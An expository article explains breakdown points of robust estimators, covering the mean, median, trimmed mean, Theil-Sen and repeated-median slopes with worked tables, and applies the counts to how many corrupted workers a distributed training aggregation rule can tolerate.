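# Breakdown points of robust estimators and the share of attackers a distributed system can tolerate

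## What is a breakdown point, and why can it not exceed one half?

An estimator is a rule that turns a set of data into one number or vector, such as an average or a slope. Its breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that must be replaced with arbitrary values to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced the concept in his 1968 doctoral dissertation at Berkeley. It belongs to robust statistics, the study of statistical methods that still work when part of the data is wrong. It is now also used in machine learning, where many computers may train one model together. Some of them may be faulty or under an attacker's control, and the breakdown point of the rule that combines their contributions limits how many such computers the training can tolerate.

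Ten measurements of the same length, in centimetres, are enough to show the idea:

9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.2, 10.3

The ten readings have a mean of 10.0 and a median of 10.0. The median is the middle of the sorted list or, with ten values, the average of the fifth and the sixth. If the instrument fails once and records 1,000 instead of 9.6, the mean jumps to 109.04, while the median moves to 10.05. If the false reading were a million, the mean would exceed 100,000 and the median would still be 10.05.

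The table below shows the effect of replacing more of the good values with 1,000, one at a time from the smallest up. It also includes a trimmed mean, which here drops the two smallest and two largest values and averages the other six.

| Values replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.02 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 109.04 | 10.07 | 10.05 |
| 2 | 208.06 | 10.13 | 10.15 |
| 3 | 307.07 | 175.13 | 10.20 |
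| 4 | 406.08 | 340.13 | 10.25 |
| 5 | 505.08 | 505.12 | 505.15 |

The mean fails at the first bad value, the trimmed mean at the third and the median at the fifth. Before it fails, each estimate stays inside the range of the good measurements. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) illustrates the same sudden failure with twenty random numbers near zero. As the numbers move one at a time about 200 units to the right, the median stays near zero for nine moves and jumps to near 100 on the tenth.

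### Hampel's idea and the finite-sample formula

Hampel arrived at the breakdown point through his dissertation's work on what statisticians now call the influence function, rather than by counting bad measurements. The influence function describes how an estimate responds to a very small amount of contamination. Much like a derivative, it is a good guide only near the point where it is calculated, so he wanted a second number to indicate how far from that point the approximation could still be useful. The simplest choice, as Hampel (2005) recalled, was the distance to the nearest pole, where the error becomes infinite. He credited Joseph Hodges's "tolerance of extreme values" from 1967 as an inspiration, but added that Hodges's concept was more limited and, formally, not even a special case of his own.

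*A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defines the breakdown point for a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size. It is the largest ε for which the estimates almost certainly stay inside some bounded region as the sample grows, whichever distribution within a distance ε of the expected one produced the data. Hampel measured distance with the Prokhorov metric. Roughly, two distributions lie within ε of each other if one can turn the first into the second by moving a share ε of the probability anywhere and the rest by no more than ε. The metric therefore covers both gross errors and rounding errors. Davies and Gather object that it also mixes them up, because the same ε stands for both a share, which has no unit, and a measurement error, which has one.

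Most later work uses a simpler version, which David Donoho and Peter Huber set out in 1983 in *The Notion of Breakdown Point*. It needs no distributions. Let $x$ be the actual sample of $n$ values and $T(x)$ the estimate, and let $y$ stand for any sample that differs from $x$ in at most $k$ places. Then

$$\varepsilon^*(T,x)=\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k:\ \sup_{y}\,|T(y)-T(x)|=\infty\Big\}.$$

For each $k$, an adversary chooses which $k$ values to replace and what to replace them with. The supremum is the largest error the adversary can force. The breakdown point is the smallest $k$ for which that error is unbounded, divided by $n$. It does not depend on how probable such a replacement is, or on how large the error is while it remains finite. For this reason, Loh (2023) calls it "a very rough notion" in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*.

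Donoho and Huber define the breakdown point as the smallest share of the data whose replacement can do unbounded harm, while some authors define it as the largest share whose replacement cannot. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use the second definition, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0 instead of $1/n$ and the median of ten numbers 4/10 instead of 5/10. The two definitions always differ by one data point. Saying that an estimator tolerates $m$ replacements out of $n$ avoids the ambiguity, because it means that $m+1$ are needed to break it.

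### The mean, the median and the trimmed mean

A single value $z$ in a sample of $n$ values contributes $z/n$ to the mean, so the mean grows without limit as $z$ does, however large $n$ is. The mean's breakdown point is therefore $1/n$, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

The breakdown points of the median and the trimmed mean both follow from how many replacements each value in a sorted sample tolerates. Suppose the sample in order is $x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$. To drag the $j$-th smallest value down without limit, an adversary has to fill the first $j$ places with hugely negative numbers, which takes $j$ replacements. To push it up without limit, the adversary has to fill every place from the $j$-th to the last with hugely positive numbers, which takes $n-j+1$. The $j$-th value therefore tolerates $\min(j-1,\,n-j)$ replacements, which is zero for the minimum and maximum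 and rises towards the middle.

For an odd sample, $n=2m+1$, the median is the value in place $m+1$ and tolerates $m$ replacements. For an even sample, $n=2m$, it is the average of the values in places $m$ and $m+1$, each of which tolerates $m-1$. In both cases the median tolerates $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ replacements (the brackets mean rounding down), which is four of ten values or five of eleven. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's breakdown point as $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, following the convention of Donoho and Huber.

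A trimmed mean drops the $g$ smallest and $g$ largest of $n$ values and averages the rest, from $x_{(g+1)}$ to $x_{(n-g)}$. With $g=0$ it is the ordinary mean, and with $g$ as large as possible it is the median. Each of the averaged order statistics tolerates at least $g$ replacements, and the smallest and largest of them tolerate exactly $g$. If $g+1$ bad values all lie far above the good ones, trimming removes $g$ of them and one stays in the average. The trimmed mean therefore tolerates $g$ bad values out of $n$, the share trimmed at each end. A mean with 20 percent trimming at each end discards 40 percent of the data but tolerates only 20 percent bad values, because an adversary can put them all at one end, and the trimming at the other end then removes good ones.

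### Replacing data and adding data

Donoho and Huber define the breakdown point by replacing values in a sample of fixed size. Others add bad points to the good data instead. If adding $k$ bad points to $N$ good ones is enough to break an estimator, the addition breakdown point is $k/(N+k)$. If replacing $k$ values in a sample of $N$ is enough, the replacement breakdown point is $k/N$. Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, worked out how the two correspond. Replacing $k$ of $n$ values leaves the same mixture as adding $k$ bad values to the $n-k$ good ones that remain.

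If a share $\varepsilon$ of all the points is bad, there are $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ bad points for every good one. Twenty percent is one bad point for every four good ones, and fifty percent is one for one. The Theil-Sen estimator of a slope breaks down at 29.3 percent, or about 41 bad points added to 100 good ones. Reading "41 per 100" as a breakdown point of 41 percent gives a figure that is far too high, because the breakdown point is a share of all 141 points.

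For the median, the adversary must add $N$ points to $N$ good ones, so the addition breakdown point is exactly one half for every sample size. The replacement breakdown point is 5/10 for ten values and 6/11 for eleven. This difference shrinks as the sample grows, and Serfling proved that, in general, if either version has a limit, the other has the same limit. He says this excuses authors who have compared one estimator's addition value with another's replacement value.

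### The ceiling of one half

The median gets as close to one half as the sample size allows. To see why a cleverer rule cannot do better, one needs a single assumption about the rule. Adding a constant $c$ to every value must add $c$ to the estimate:

$$T(x_1+c,\dots,x_n+c)=T(x_1,\dots,x_n)+c.$$

An estimator is translation equivariant if adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property.

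The ten measurements can be altered in two ways using a large number, say $c=1{,}000$. List A keeps the first five values and adds 1,000 to the last five. List B subtracts 1,000 from the first five and keeps the last five. Each list differs from the original in five places. But list A is also list B with 1,000 added to every entry, so $T(A)=T(B)+1{,}000$ by equivariance. Since the two estimates are 1,000 apart, at least one of them must be 500 or more from the original estimate. Since $c$ can be as large as one likes, the error has no bound. Five replacements out of ten are therefore enough to break every equivariant rule. The median divides the error evenly, giving 510 on list A and −490 on list B, each 500 from the truth.

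With an odd number of values, the two camps have $(n-1)/2$ and $(n+1)/2$ members, and the same argument applies. The bound is $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, and Müller, in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points*, notes that the median attains it. For eleven values the bound is 6/11, slightly over one half, but the share that the rule tolerates is strictly below one half at every sample size.

Someone who sees only list A, with five values near 10 and five near 1,010, cannot tell from the data which group is honest, even if told that exactly half the values are. The same argument applies to Hampel's distributions. *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003) uses an equal mixture of a distribution and a distant copy of it. This mixture lies within distance one half of both. An equivariant estimator with a breakdown point above one half would have to stay near both centres at once.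 A consistent estimator, one that approaches the true value as data accumulate, cannot do this.

#### What happens without equivariance

Without equivariance, the breakdown point can exceed one half. An estimator that always returns 7, for example, never breaks down. Davies and Gather gave a less trivial example, which caps an ordinary estimate so that it stays between $-n$ and $n$, where $n$ is the sample size. The result is bounded for any given sample size, so by the formula it never breaks down. As the sample grows, the caps widen and the estimate still converges to the right answer. Prior knowledge can have the same effect. If a length must lie between 0 and 20 centimetres, an estimator can use those limits, and bad data cannot push it beyond them.

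Their theorem states exactly how equivariance limits the breakdown point. An equivariant estimator has to follow certain transformations of the data, such as shifting or rescaling. The theorem uses only those that move the estimate arbitrarily far when repeated. Let Δ be the largest share of the data that any one of these transformations leaves in place. For large samples, the breakdown point is then at most $(1-\Delta)/2$. Shifts move every point, so for them Δ is zero and the bound is the familiar one half.

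For measures of spread the ceiling can be lower. The 2007 paper gives eleven readings, five of which equal 1.3. Rescaling the data around 1.3 leaves those five in place, so Δ is 5/11 and, after rounding, no estimator of spread that scales with the data can have a breakdown point above 3/11. The usual robust choice, the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their median), does worse here. Changing just one of the other six readings to 1.3 makes six of the eleven equal, and the measured spread falls to zero, which counts as breakdown.

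Davies and Gather went further, saying they knew of no case in which anyone had proved a ceiling below 1 for a reasonable class of estimators without appealing to equivariance. Several statisticians who commented on the paper disliked the implications. Xuming He thought that capping an estimate met the definition but violated its spirit. Marc Genton and André Lucas proposed to count an estimator as broken once it no longer carries information about the good data. The capped rule then fails after one wild value, because it sits at its cap regardless of the other values. Davies and Gather replied that adding a tiny data-dependent term to the capped rule restores a breakdown point of 1 under the new definition too. Their reply is mathematically correct, but Genton and Lucas's objection still matters in practice, because an estimate stuck at an arbitrary limit is of little use even though it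 is finite.

#### How special is the worst case?

The proof relies on a second group of points that copies the first exactly. Davies and Gather illustrate this with the values 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 together with a copy of all three moved far away. Every equivariant rule breaks on that sample. But if one entry of the copy changes by 0.01, one can write an equivariant rule that identifies the original pattern and keeps the estimate near it. David Tyler added a less contrived case, a family of estimators in which points far from the centre lose all their influence. Bad values break these estimators only if they form a fairly tight cluster, so even a majority of bad values does not break them if it is scattered more widely than the good ones.

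One half can be too pessimistic for accidental errors, which seldom form a consistent pattern. Peter Rousseeuw answered that breakdown is a worst-case concept, and that one bad configuration is enough to cause it. His answer is most persuasive when an opponent can see the good values before choosing the bad ones, since copying the good values with a fixed offset is then no harder than any other attack.

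### From data points to workers

Such an opponent can appear in distributed machine learning. In the basic arrangement, several computers, called workers, each hold some training data. In every round, each worker uses its own data to compute an update, a vector whose entries say how much to change each adjustable parameter to improve the model on that data. A central server combines the updates into one vector using an aggregation rule, usually the average, applies it to the model and sends the updated model back for the next round.

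A corrupted worker, which the literature calls Byzantine, may send anything. It can see what the other workers send and may collude with other corrupted workers. The server does not know which workers are corrupted. Let $n$ be the number of workers and $f$ the number of corrupted ones, so that $f/n$ is the corrupted share.

The aggregation rule is an estimator whose data are the $n$ messages that reach the server. Donoho and Huber's definition therefore applies, with each corrupted worker counting as one replaced value. Averaging again has a breakdown point of $1/n$, and an attacker, unlike a random failure, can steer the average to a chosen value. Suppose that for one parameter nine honest workers send the nine measurements left after removing 9.6, which add up to 90.4. A corrupted tenth worker can make the average 42 by sending 329.6.

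If a rule counts every message once, a worker with a hundred training examples and a worker with a million each count as one input. A share of workers can therefore be very different from a share of training data. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (Labo, 2024) analyses an estimator that takes the medians of small groups and then the median of those medians. With five groups of five values, an adversary has to corrupt three values in each of three groups, which is nine of the 25 values, or 36 percent. With the plain median of all 25, the adversary would have to corrupt thirteen. If each group is one worker's data and the workers report their medians honestly, nine well-placed false data points are enough. An attacker who controls the workers themselves needs three of the five, or 60 percent, but does not have to falsify any data.

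The distinction between replacing and adding inputs also applies to distributed systems. If the list of workers is fixed, an attacker replaces inputs by taking over some of the workers. If anyone may join, the attacker can instead add workers to the $N$ honest ones, and needs to add $N$ to make up half of the total.

The two-camps argument applies here almost unchanged. If five of ten workers send honest updates, the other five can send the same updates, all shifted by one large vector, because they know the honest messages and can agree on the vector. The error of any aggregation rule that shifts with its inputs can then be arbitrarily large, so no such rule tolerates more than four corrupted workers out of ten. A server can formally avoid this limit by capping the length of the combined update, as the capped estimator does. But if it averages the messages before applying the cap, a single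 corrupted worker can still choose which direction the model moves in each round.

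## Why does Theil-Sen break at 29.3 percent and the repeated median at 50?

The median of a list of numbers tolerates bad values in just under half of the list. But many quantities, such as the slope of a line, take more than one data point to compute. A slope estimator therefore has to combine points before it can take a median, and how it combines them determines how many bad points it tolerates.

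Suppose that $n$ points $(x_i,y_i)$ lie roughly along a line. The line through points $i$ and $j$ has the slope

$$b_{ij}=\frac{y_j-y_i}{x_j-x_i}.$$

The Theil-Sen estimator is the median of the slopes of all pairs:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{TS}}=\operatorname*{median}_{i<j}\, b_{ij}.$$

Henri Theil proposed the Theil-Sen estimator in 1950, and Pranab Sen extended it in 1968 to data in which several points share an x-value. *Consistency and Asymptotic Distribution of the Theil-Sen Estimator* (Peng, Wang and Wang, 2007) leaves out pairs of points with the same x-value, since the line through them is vertical and has no slope.

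The repeated median takes its medians in two stages. For each point, it takes the median slope of the lines from that point to all the others. The estimate is the median of these $n$ medians:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{RM}}=\operatorname*{median}_{i}\ \operatorname*{median}_{j\neq i}\, b_{ij}.$$

*Robust Regression Using Repeated Medians* (Siegel, 1980) presented the repeated median as an improvement on earlier median-based ways of fitting a line, which had breakdown points below the median's 50 percent.

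### Both estimators on six points

These six points lie close to the line $y=2x$:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 12.0 |

The six points form 15 pairs. The next table gives the slope from each point to every other point, rounded to two decimals, with the median of each row at the end. Every slope appears twice, once in the row for each of its two points.

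| Point | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 | Row median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.80 | 2.05 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.80 | – | 2.30 | 1.95 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.30 | – | 1.60 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.60 | – | 2.30 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 1.95 | 2.30 | – | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 1.90 | – | 1.98 |

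The Theil-Sen estimate is the eighth largest of the 15 slopes, 1.98. The repeated median is the median of the last column, whose two middle values are both 1.98, so the two estimators happen to agree. Least squares, the standard method, minimizes the sum of squared vertical errors and gives 1.99.

Now let an adversary raise the sixth y-value to 1,000, then the fifth to 500, then the fourth to 250.

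| Points corrupted | Least squares | Theil-Sen | Repeated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 143.13 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 185.13 | 165.37 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 192.05 | 199.58 | 243.80 |

In a sample of six points, least squares fails when one point is bad, Theil-Sen when two are, and the repeated median when three are. Two of six is 33 percent, which is above Theil-Sen's breakdown point of 29.3 percent, and three of six is 50 percent, the repeated median's breakdown point.

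### Counting clean pairs

A bad point spoils every slope that involves it. One bad point among six spoils five of the 15 slopes, so most are still clean. A second bad point spoils four more, and with nine of the 15 slopes bad, the median slope is bad too.

In a large sample the calculation takes one line. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the points is bad, a pair is clean only if both of its points are, so the share of clean pairs is $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The median of the slopes breaks down when the clean pairs fall to one half:

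$$(1-\varepsilon)^2=\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon=1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.293.$$

When 29.3 percent of the points are bad, half of the pairs consist of two good points, 41.4 percent join a good point to a bad one, and 8.6 percent consist of two bad points. Theil-Sen takes its median over pairs, so it breaks down once half of them contain a bad point, even though 70.7 percent of the points are still good.

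This count proves only that the estimator is safe below 29.3 percent. To break it just above that share, an adversary must also push the bad slopes in the same direction, because large positive and large negative slopes would partly cancel in the ordering. The adversary can easily do this by placing the bad points to the right of all the good ones, far above them and on a steeply rising line. Every line joining a bad point to any other point then rises steeply. The false values 250, 500 and 1,000 have this pattern.

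An adversary who can change only y-values may do less damage. Raising a point in the middle of the x-range increases the slopes of the lines joining it to points on its left and decreases the slopes of those joining it to points on its right, so its bad slopes end up at both ends of the ordering. The breakdown point is still 29.3 percent because its definition lets the adversary replace whole points.

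For small samples, the exact counts are more useful than the limit. There are $N=n(n-1)/2$ slopes, and their median tolerates $\lfloor (N-1)/2\rfloor$ bad ones. With $f$ bad points, $(n-f)(n-f-1)/2$ slopes remain clean. Ten points give 45 slopes, whose median tolerates 22 bad ones. The estimator therefore tolerates two bad points, which spoil 17 slopes, but not three, which spoil 24. A hundred points give 4,950 slopes, whose median tolerates 2,474 bad ones. The estimator then tolerates 29 bad points, which spoil 2,465 slopes, but not 30, which spoil 2,535.

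Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, solved the same inequality for an estimator that averages pairs of values. Since the pairs are the same, their formula also gives the largest number of bad points that Theil-Sen tolerates:

$$f_{\max}=\left\lfloor n-\tfrac12-\sqrt{\left(n-\tfrac12\right)^2-2\left\lfloor\frac{n^2-n-2}{4}\right\rfloor}\ \right\rfloor .$$

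The table gives the results for several sample sizes, together with the numbers for the repeated median.

| Points | Slopes | Theil-Sen tolerates | Clean slopes at that number | Clean slopes with one more bad point | Repeated median tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 2 | 28 | 21 | 4 |
| 20 | 190 | 5 | 105 | 91 | 9 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 14 | 630 | 595 | 24 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 29 | 2,485 | 2,415 | 49 |
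| 1,000 | 499,500 | 292 | 250,278 | 249,571 | 499 |

Theil-Sen tolerates only 20 percent bad points in a sample of ten, and 25 percent in a sample of twenty. The share does not rise steadily with sample size, because the number of bad points has to be whole. The estimator tolerates four bad points out of 15, or 26.7 percent, but only four out of 17, or 23.5 percent. Taking 29.3 percent of the sample size and rounding down can give a number that is too high. For seven points it gives two, but two bad points leave ten clean slopes out of 21, which is fewer than half, so the estimator breaks.

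### Larger subsets and more variables

Siegel generalised the count to any quantity that takes $k$ points to determine. If an estimator computes that quantity from every subset of $k$ points and takes the median of all the results, a subset is clean with a share of $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. Setting this equal to one half gives the breakdown point

$$\varepsilon^*=1-2^{-1/k}.$$

The breakdown point is 29.3 percent for $k=2$, 20.6 percent for $k=3$ and 15.9 percent for $k=4$. For large $k$ it is roughly $0.69/k$. For $k=1$ it is 50 percent. Peng and colleagues mention an example in which the line must pass through the origin, so each point determines a slope by itself, and the median of those slopes has a breakdown point of 50 percent. The drop from 50 to 29.3 percent therefore comes from not knowing where the line crosses the vertical axis, at least for an estimator that takes a single median of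 all its slopes.

Regression on several variables needs larger subsets, which lowers the breakdown point. Fitting a plane to two explanatory variables and an intercept takes three points, so pooling all the planes gives a breakdown point of 20.6 percent. With ten variables and an intercept, each fit takes eleven points and the breakdown point falls to 6.1 percent. Software users can easily miss this drop, because *Theil-Sen Regression*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives only the 29.3 percent figure for simple regression, with one explanatory variable. The page also states that if the model has an intercept, each subset needs at least one more point than there are variables.

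Subsets may also contain more points than are needed to determine the line or plane. *The Theil-Sen Estimators in a Multiple Linear Regression Model* (Dang, Peng and colleagues, 2015) fits a line or plane by least squares to every subset of $m$ points and combines the results with a median for vectors. The choice of $m$ sets the balance between robustness and precision. Robustness is greatest when $m$ equals the number of parameters. When $m=n$, the only subset is the full dataset, and the estimator is ordinary least squares. For a line, raising $m$ from two to five lowers the breakdown point from 29.3 to 12.9 percent by Siegel's formula, since a larger subset is more likely to contain a bad point.

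### Why nested medians keep the 50 percent

The slopes of the six points with two of them corrupted show how the repeated median avoids this loss.

| Point | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 | Row median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.80 | 2.05 | 1.90 | 124.48 | 199.58 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 1.80 | – | 2.30 | 1.95 | 165.37 | 249.03 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.30 | – | 1.60 | 246.90 | 331.27 | 2.30 |
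| 4 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.60 | – | 492.20 | 496.10 | 1.95 |
| 5 (bad) | 124.48 | 165.37 | 246.90 | 492.20 | – | 500.00 | 246.90 |
| 6 (bad) | 199.58 | 249.03 | 331.27 | 496.10 | 500.00 | – | 331.27 |

Theil-Sen pools all the slopes, and most of them are bad. But a good point's row has only two bad slopes out of five, so the row median is a reasonable slope. The rows of the two bad points contain only bad slopes, but each row contributes just one number to the final median. Four of the six row medians are good, and the estimate is 2.30.

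The general argument for a line has the same two steps. Let $g$ be the number of untouched points. The row of an untouched point contains $n-1$ slopes, of which $g-1$ are clean. If $g-1>(n-1)/2$, or $g>(n+1)/2$, the clean slopes are a majority and the row's median is bounded. At least $g$ of the $n$ inputs to the final median are then bounded, which is also a majority. The estimate therefore stays bounded whenever more than $(n+1)/2$ points are untouched, which allows four bad points out of ten, or 49 out of a hundred.

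Siegel's theorem extends this to quantities determined by $k$ points, using $k$ nested medians. The estimate stays bounded whenever more than $(n+k-1)/2$ points are untouched, provided that every set of $k$ untouched points determines a value. For a line, this condition means that no two untouched points share an x-value.

The proof is by induction on $k$. For $k=1$ the estimator is the ordinary median, and the condition says that more than half of the values are clean. For a larger $k$, choose any $k-1$ untouched points and take the innermost median, which runs over the other $n-k+1$ points. Of these, $g-k+1$ are untouched, and since $g>(n+k-1)/2$,

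$$g-k+1>\frac{n-k+1}{2}.$$

More than half of the values in the innermost median are therefore clean, so the median is bounded. This leaves an estimator with $k-1$ nested medians, whose starting values are bounded for every set of $k-1$ untouched points. The theorem requires more than $(n+k-2)/2$ untouched points for this estimator, and $g$ exceeds that too. Repeating the step reduces $k$ to 1.

Each additional parameter raises the nested median's threshold of $(n+k-1)/2$ untouched points by half a point, whatever the sample size, so the share of bad points it tolerates still approaches 50 percent as the sample grows. Pooling all the subsets makes each additional parameter reduce the tolerance far more. With 100 points, ten variables and an intercept, $k=11$, and the nested median needs 56 untouched points, so it tolerates 44 bad ones. If the estimator pools all subsets of eleven points instead,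 clean subsets remain a majority only up to five bad points.

Rousseeuw, in *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984), proved that no slope estimator tolerates more bad points than the repeated median if adding a line of slope $d$ to all the y-values changes its estimate by $d$. His proof adapts the argument that limits the breakdown point to one half when estimating a single number, in which the bad values form a shifted copy of the good ones. For a line, the adversary tilts the copy around one of the points. That point stays where it is and fits both groups, so the adversary does not have to replace it. With eleven points, one is the pivot, five stay in place and five tilt, so five replacements are enough to break any such estimator, whereas breaking the median of eleven numbers takes six.

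The repeated median is slow to compute when there are many variables. Siegel gives its computing time as proportional to $n^k$. In the example with ten variables, there are about 141 trillion ways to choose eleven points from 100, so computing the nested median is impractical. For a single line the problem is minor. Hössjer, Rousseeuw and Croux (1994), in *Asymptotics of the Repeated Median Slope Estimator*, used a simple algorithm that takes on the order of $n^2$ steps and a faster one that takes $n\log^2 n$, which let them handle samples of 40,000 points. They also point out that with two or more slopes to estimate, the result depends on how one expresses the variables. An analyst who replaces two variables with their sum and their difference has the same information but may get a different plane.

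### The price in efficiency

When all the data are good, a robust estimator usually varies more from sample to sample than least squares does. Its efficiency is the variance of the least-squares estimate divided by its own variance. This is normally calculated for data with Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors, for which least squares is the best choice. An estimator with an efficiency of 50 percent needs twice as many points as least squares for the same precision.

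In 1994, Hössjer and colleagues gave efficiencies of 91.5 percent for Theil-Sen and 40.5 percent for the repeated median in large samples where both the x-values and the errors are Gaussian. To match the precision of least squares, Theil-Sen therefore needs about 9 percent more data, and the repeated median needs almost two and a half times as much. The repeated median's efficiency is exactly $4/\pi^2$, the square of the ordinary median's efficiency of $2/\pi$, or 63.7 percent. For Theil-Sen in the same setting, Peng and colleagues' formula for the limiting variance gives an efficiency of $9/\pi^2$, or 91.2 percent, slightly below the 1994 figure. For evenly spaced x-values, the formula gives $3/\pi$, or 95.5 percent.

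The 40.5 percent is too pessimistic for most real samples. Hössjer and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets at each of 16 sample sizes:

| Points | Efficiency of the repeated median |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38.2% |
| 20 | 53.2% |
| 40 | 59.9% |
| 100 | 61.4% |
| 800 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 55.1% |
| 40,000 | 53.7% |
| limit | 40.5% |

From 20 to 40,000 points, the efficiency stays between 53 and 62 percent. The large-sample theory omits a remainder term that shrinks so slowly that even 40,000 points are far from the limit. For samples of a few dozen to a thousand points, the estimator realistically needs about two thirds more data, rather than two and a half times as much.

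Siegel's own simulations gave higher efficiencies for small samples. With Gaussian x-values drawn at random, he found 53 percent for ten points and 61 percent for twenty. These figures are higher mostly because Siegel compared the repeated median with the actual variance of least squares, which for such data is $1/(n-3)$, while Hössjer and colleagues used a theoretical minimum variance of $1/n$. For ten points the ratio of the two benchmarks is 10/7, which raises 38.2 percent to 54.6, close to Siegel's result. With evenly spaced x-values, he found still higher efficiencies of 69 percent for ten points and 73 percent for twenty.

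Part of the loss comes from using a median at the second stage, where another robust estimator would also work. Hössjer and colleagues replaced this outer median with a Huber estimator, which averages the central values and limits the weight of distant ones. This lowered the variance by roughly 12 percent in samples of 10 to 200 points. The breakdown point stays at 50 percent as long as the outer estimator's own breakdown point is 50 percent.

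Even modest contamination makes Theil-Sen more accurate than least squares. Tasdan (2026), in *Smoothed Rank-Based Regression Estimation Using Wilcoxon Score Functions*, simulated samples of 50 points. With purely Gaussian errors, the mean squared error of Theil-Sen was 24 percent larger than that of least squares, a bigger gap than large-sample theory predicts. When a tenth of the errors came from a distribution ten times as wide, the mean squared error of least squares was 6.6 times that of Theil-Sen. The outliers were random, with no adversary coordinating them, and their share was well below Theil-Sen's breakdown point.

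For most accidental errors, Theil-Sen is the better choice because it loses little precision and tolerates more than a quarter of the data being wrong. The repeated median is worth its disadvantages when the bad share could exceed 29 percent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of language models, uses both. It treats a relationship between expert ratings and a separate measure as robust only if several statistics, including the Theil-Sen and repeated median slopes, are positive. If the repeated median slope is not positive, the paper concludes that either too many of the data are bad or there is no meaningful relationship.

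### The same count for averages

The Hodges-Lehmann estimator, which estimates the centre of a list of numbers rather than a line, also breaks down at 29.3 percent. *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1963) derived it from tests that use only the ranks of the data. The estimator takes the average of every pair of values and then the median of those averages. An average is clean only if both values are, so the share of clean averages is again $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ and the breakdown point is again $1-1/\sqrt2$. This is lower than the plain median's breakdown point, but the estimator is more efficient with Gaussian data, at 95.5 percent compared with 63.7 percent for the median.

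Pairing each value with itself as well can change the tolerance in small samples, but not in large ones. Suppose the three smallest of the ten length measurements between 9.6 and 10.3 centimetres are replaced with 1,000. Without self-pairs, 21 of the 45 averages are clean, and the median is 504.95. With self-pairs, 28 of the 55 are clean, so the median, which is the 28th smallest, is the largest clean average, 10.3. Park and colleagues accordingly list a tolerance of two out of ten without self-pairs and three out of ten with them.

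They report a similar trade-off between efficiency and breakdown point for measures of spread. The median absolute deviation tolerates corruption of almost half of the data but has an efficiency of only 37 percent. The Shamos estimator, which takes the median distance between all pairs of values, has an efficiency of 86.3 percent and a breakdown point of 29.3 percent. The same count of pairs applies to workers in distributed training. If a server averaged every pair of workers' updates and took the median of those averages for each parameter, it would tolerate at most 29.3 percent corrupted workers, even though a median of the individual updates would tolerate almost half.

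### Other ways to fit a robust line

Using absolute values or medians does not by itself make a regression robust. Least absolute error regression minimises the sum of the absolute vertical distances from the points to the line. For a single list of numbers, the same criterion gives the median. The regression's breakdown point is zero, however, because one point with an extreme x-value has enough leverage to control the fit.

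Suppose the good points have x-values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a bad point lies at $x=100$. If the line misses the bad point, we can tilt it towards that point, pivoting at $x=3$. Changing the slope by $b$ adds at most $6b$ to the total error at the good points, because their distances from the pivot are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. It removes $97b$ from the error at the bad point. Tilting therefore reduces the total error until the line passes through the bad point, however high or low that point is. This method is more fragile than Theil-Sen and also less precise, with an efficiency of 63.7 percent on Gaussian data.

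The Brown-Mood method splits the points into two equal groups, one with low x-values and one with high x-values, and chooses the line for which the median vertical error is zero in each group. An adversary can control the line by controlling half of the points in one group, which is a quarter of all the points, so the breakdown point is 25 percent.

Least median of squares, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, replaces the sum in least squares with a median, so it chooses the line with the smallest median squared vertical error. This is equivalent to finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half of the points. For a line, its breakdown point is $\lfloor n/2\rfloor/n$, the same as that of the repeated median. With more variables it is slightly lower, though a variant that minimises a slightly larger order statistic than the median attains the maximum there too. Unlike the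 repeated median, the method does not depend on how one expresses the explanatory variables.

Least median of squares is less precise than most estimators. Its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many points, whereas most estimators have an error that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ and need only four times as many. Its efficiency compared with least squares therefore falls towards zero as the sample grows. Rousseeuw's remedy is to start from the robust line and take one further step with a more precise estimator, which ignores points far from that line. This can bring the large-sample efficiency above 95 percent, so an estimator can have a high breakdown point without losing as much precision as the repeated median does.

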